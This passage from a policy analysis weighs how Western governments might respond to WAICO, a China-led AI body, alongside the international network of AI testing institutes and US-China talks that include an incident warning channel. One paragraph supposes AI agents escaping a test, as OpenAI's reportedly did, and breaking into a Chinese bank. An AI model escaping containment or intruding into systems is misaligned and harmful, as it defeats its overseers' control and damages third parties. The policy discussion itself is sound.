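Members of the network of national AI safety institutes test models themselves, which the UN panel cannot do. The network's ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

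China is not a member of the network and cannot join it, so Beijing would have little reason to accept the network's verdicts. It might accept the network's methods, however. If British and Japanese testers published how they had tested an open-weight Chinese model, Chinese researchers could repeat the test and would have to explain any different result. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the institutes, links several universities and laboratories and could do this work.

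Admitting China would make the network's findings harder for Beijing to dismiss, but might make members less willing to share sensitive results. The United States has already withdrawn from the joint testing, and Chinese membership would make its return less likely. The network could avoid the question of membership by running joint exercises with China on particular models. Kenya, which belongs to both the network and WAICO, could also bring the network's methods to WAICO's Council.

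### Washington and Beijing talk directly

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they called "super intelligence" and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

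On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

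Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention whether the new dialogue had met. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their talks cover the danger of military AI, which neither WAICO nor the UN panel can deal with.

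The incident channel could prevent a war even if the two governments never agree on a safety standard. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did, and then break into a Chinese bank. Without a warning, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. Through the channel, the US could quickly explain what had happened and help the bank stop the intrusion.

But neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Companies also have to tell their governments about an incident before the governments can tell each other.

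Beijing would probably believe an American warning about an American model, because the US would have little reason to invent a problem that embarrasses it. Beijing could more easily dismiss an American warning about a Chinese model, particularly when Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. The US Commerce Department also tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. The dialogue can therefore help with accidents, but judging the two countries' models would require somebody less involved in their rivalry. The talks also exclude Europe, India and all other countries, which would hear about an incident only if Washington or Beijing chose to tell them.

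### Would joining early change WAICO?

European governments joined the AIIB while its charter was still a draft, but WAICO's founders have already signed theirs. The rules of procedure, leadership, budget and working groups are still undecided. The rules of procedure could determine whether observers see documents and whether the Council can act between its annual meetings. A working group on safety could test models and publish the results, or it could send every result to the Council and wait for a response.

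A Western government that decided to join today might still be too late to influence the first rules. The Council would have to approve the government's application, and the country's parliament would usually have to approve the treaty. Meanwhile, China and two other states could bring the agreement into force and start work. A new member would have one vote out of 39. The EU states could block decisions if all 27 joined and voted together, but they are very unlikely to do so while the Commission is tied to an American coalition.

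Western governments that joined would also have little to bargain with. WAICO does not need their money as the AIIB did, so they could offer mainly expertise and prestige. China may value those, if reports of an approach to the Commission are accurate, but probably not enough to let foreigners publish damaging findings about its leading companies.

Western governments have a better chance of influencing the rules through countries that have already signed. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya could ratify early and propose that WAICO publish its accounts, admit observers and let a technical committee report its own results. Western governments could help by training these countries' officials and sharing draft rules. The help would have to be open and modest, because a proposal that looked as if Washington had written it would probably fail.

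### Six ways to respond

The table gives a verdict on each option as of December 2026.

| Option | How it could make AI safer | Do it now? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Votes on rules, budget and working groups | No | WAICO publishes a finding that embarrasses a Chinese company |
| Observer status | Early knowledge of plans and a chance to comment | Yes, for some governments | Rules that keep observers out of the meetings that matter |
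| Conditional entry | Better rules in exchange for membership | Prepare the terms | China shows that it will, or won't, negotiate |
| Technical links | Shared test methods and incident reports | Yes | Evidence that partners use the work to build attacks |
| Opposition | Fewer states adopt weak or repressive standards | No | WAICO starts to spread such standards |
| Other bodies | Independent assessments, tests and warnings | Yes | They lose their independence or stop producing results |

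Supporters of full membership can fairly say that Chinese models will spread whether or not Western governments join. If WAICO's members adopt common tests for those models, governments outside will have no vote on the tests. But WAICO has no safety programme yet, so a new member would be endorsing a body that has only promised one. Caster, in the CEIAS collection, already accuses Serbia of lending WAICO early legitimacy, and a German or British signature would lend far more. A member that changed its mind would also need at least a year to leave.

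An observer gives WAICO some prestige too, since Beijing could still publicize a British diplomat's attendance. But an observer does not share responsibility for WAICO's decisions and can simply stop attending. As observers, Britain, Canada or the EU could learn which standards members were discussing and warn members about known flaws in a model. This would be worthwhile only if observers could attend working groups as well as ceremonies.

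Conditional entry would try to repeat Australia's approach to the AIIB, which was to publish its conditions and wait for the final text. Three conditions seem reasonable for WAICO. It should publish its rules and accounts, let technical staff release test results without a Council vote, and refuse money from companies whose models it tests. Governments would have to agree on these terms in advance. Otherwise, China could offer one of them a prominent post and weaken the others' bargaining position. In 2015, European governments hurried to follow Britain into the AIIB. China might also accept the terms on paper and ignore them, so members should not commit until a technical committee has released at least one unwelcome result.

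The case for opposing WAICO is stronger than it was for the AIIB. Pax Silica gives countries a reason to side with Washington, which the campaign against the bank never did, and a police force that learns to use AI for surveillance can do lasting harm. Membership figures also hint that pressure is working. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that WAICO had 38 members by 19 August, and China's foreign ministry still counted 38 in November. But the countries most eager to join may already have done so.

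Opposing WAICO would do little for safety, even if it kept the body small. Pax Silica deals with supply chains and doesn't test models, and countries outside WAICO could still download Chinese models. A country forced to choose might also pick China, which would make it harder for Western testers to reach the officials who use those models. Opposing particular standards, such as one that ignored privacy, would be more sensible than punishing countries for joining.

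Technical links already exist. *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (China Economic Net, 2026) reports that the chair of a security standards group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, says China is the group's largest partner and Europeans want to be more involved. China Economic Net is a Chinese state outlet, so it had good reason to choose a flattering quotation. Still, the example shows that engineers from rival countries can work on standards together without their governments joining a Chinese-led organisation.

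### What to share, and with whom

Sharing know-how is riskier than attending meetings. To test whether a model can attack a power grid, testers may have to build tools that help it do so, and those tools would be just as useful to an attacker. If a government gave them to a WAICO working group, they could reach 38 governments, including those of Russia, Iran and Belarus. A direct exchange with Chinese testers would expose the tools to fewer people, but a rival would still have them.

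A simple rule would be to share only what would be safe to publish. That includes the definition of a serious incident, a standard form for reporting one, methods for measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and general results. It excludes model weights, unpatched software flaws and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. China would probably object to some of these limits. In July Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). His objection is fair when governments withhold harmless research, but his own government would also be very unlikely to share its best hacking tools.

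Western testing institutes could start by testing a Chinese model whose weights are public. They could invite Chinese researchers to repeat the tests, give the developer time to fix any serious flaw, and then send the results to WAICO's Secretariat. No government would have to join a new body, and nobody would have to reveal secrets. If the model did badly, Western governments would also learn whether WAICO would warn its members.
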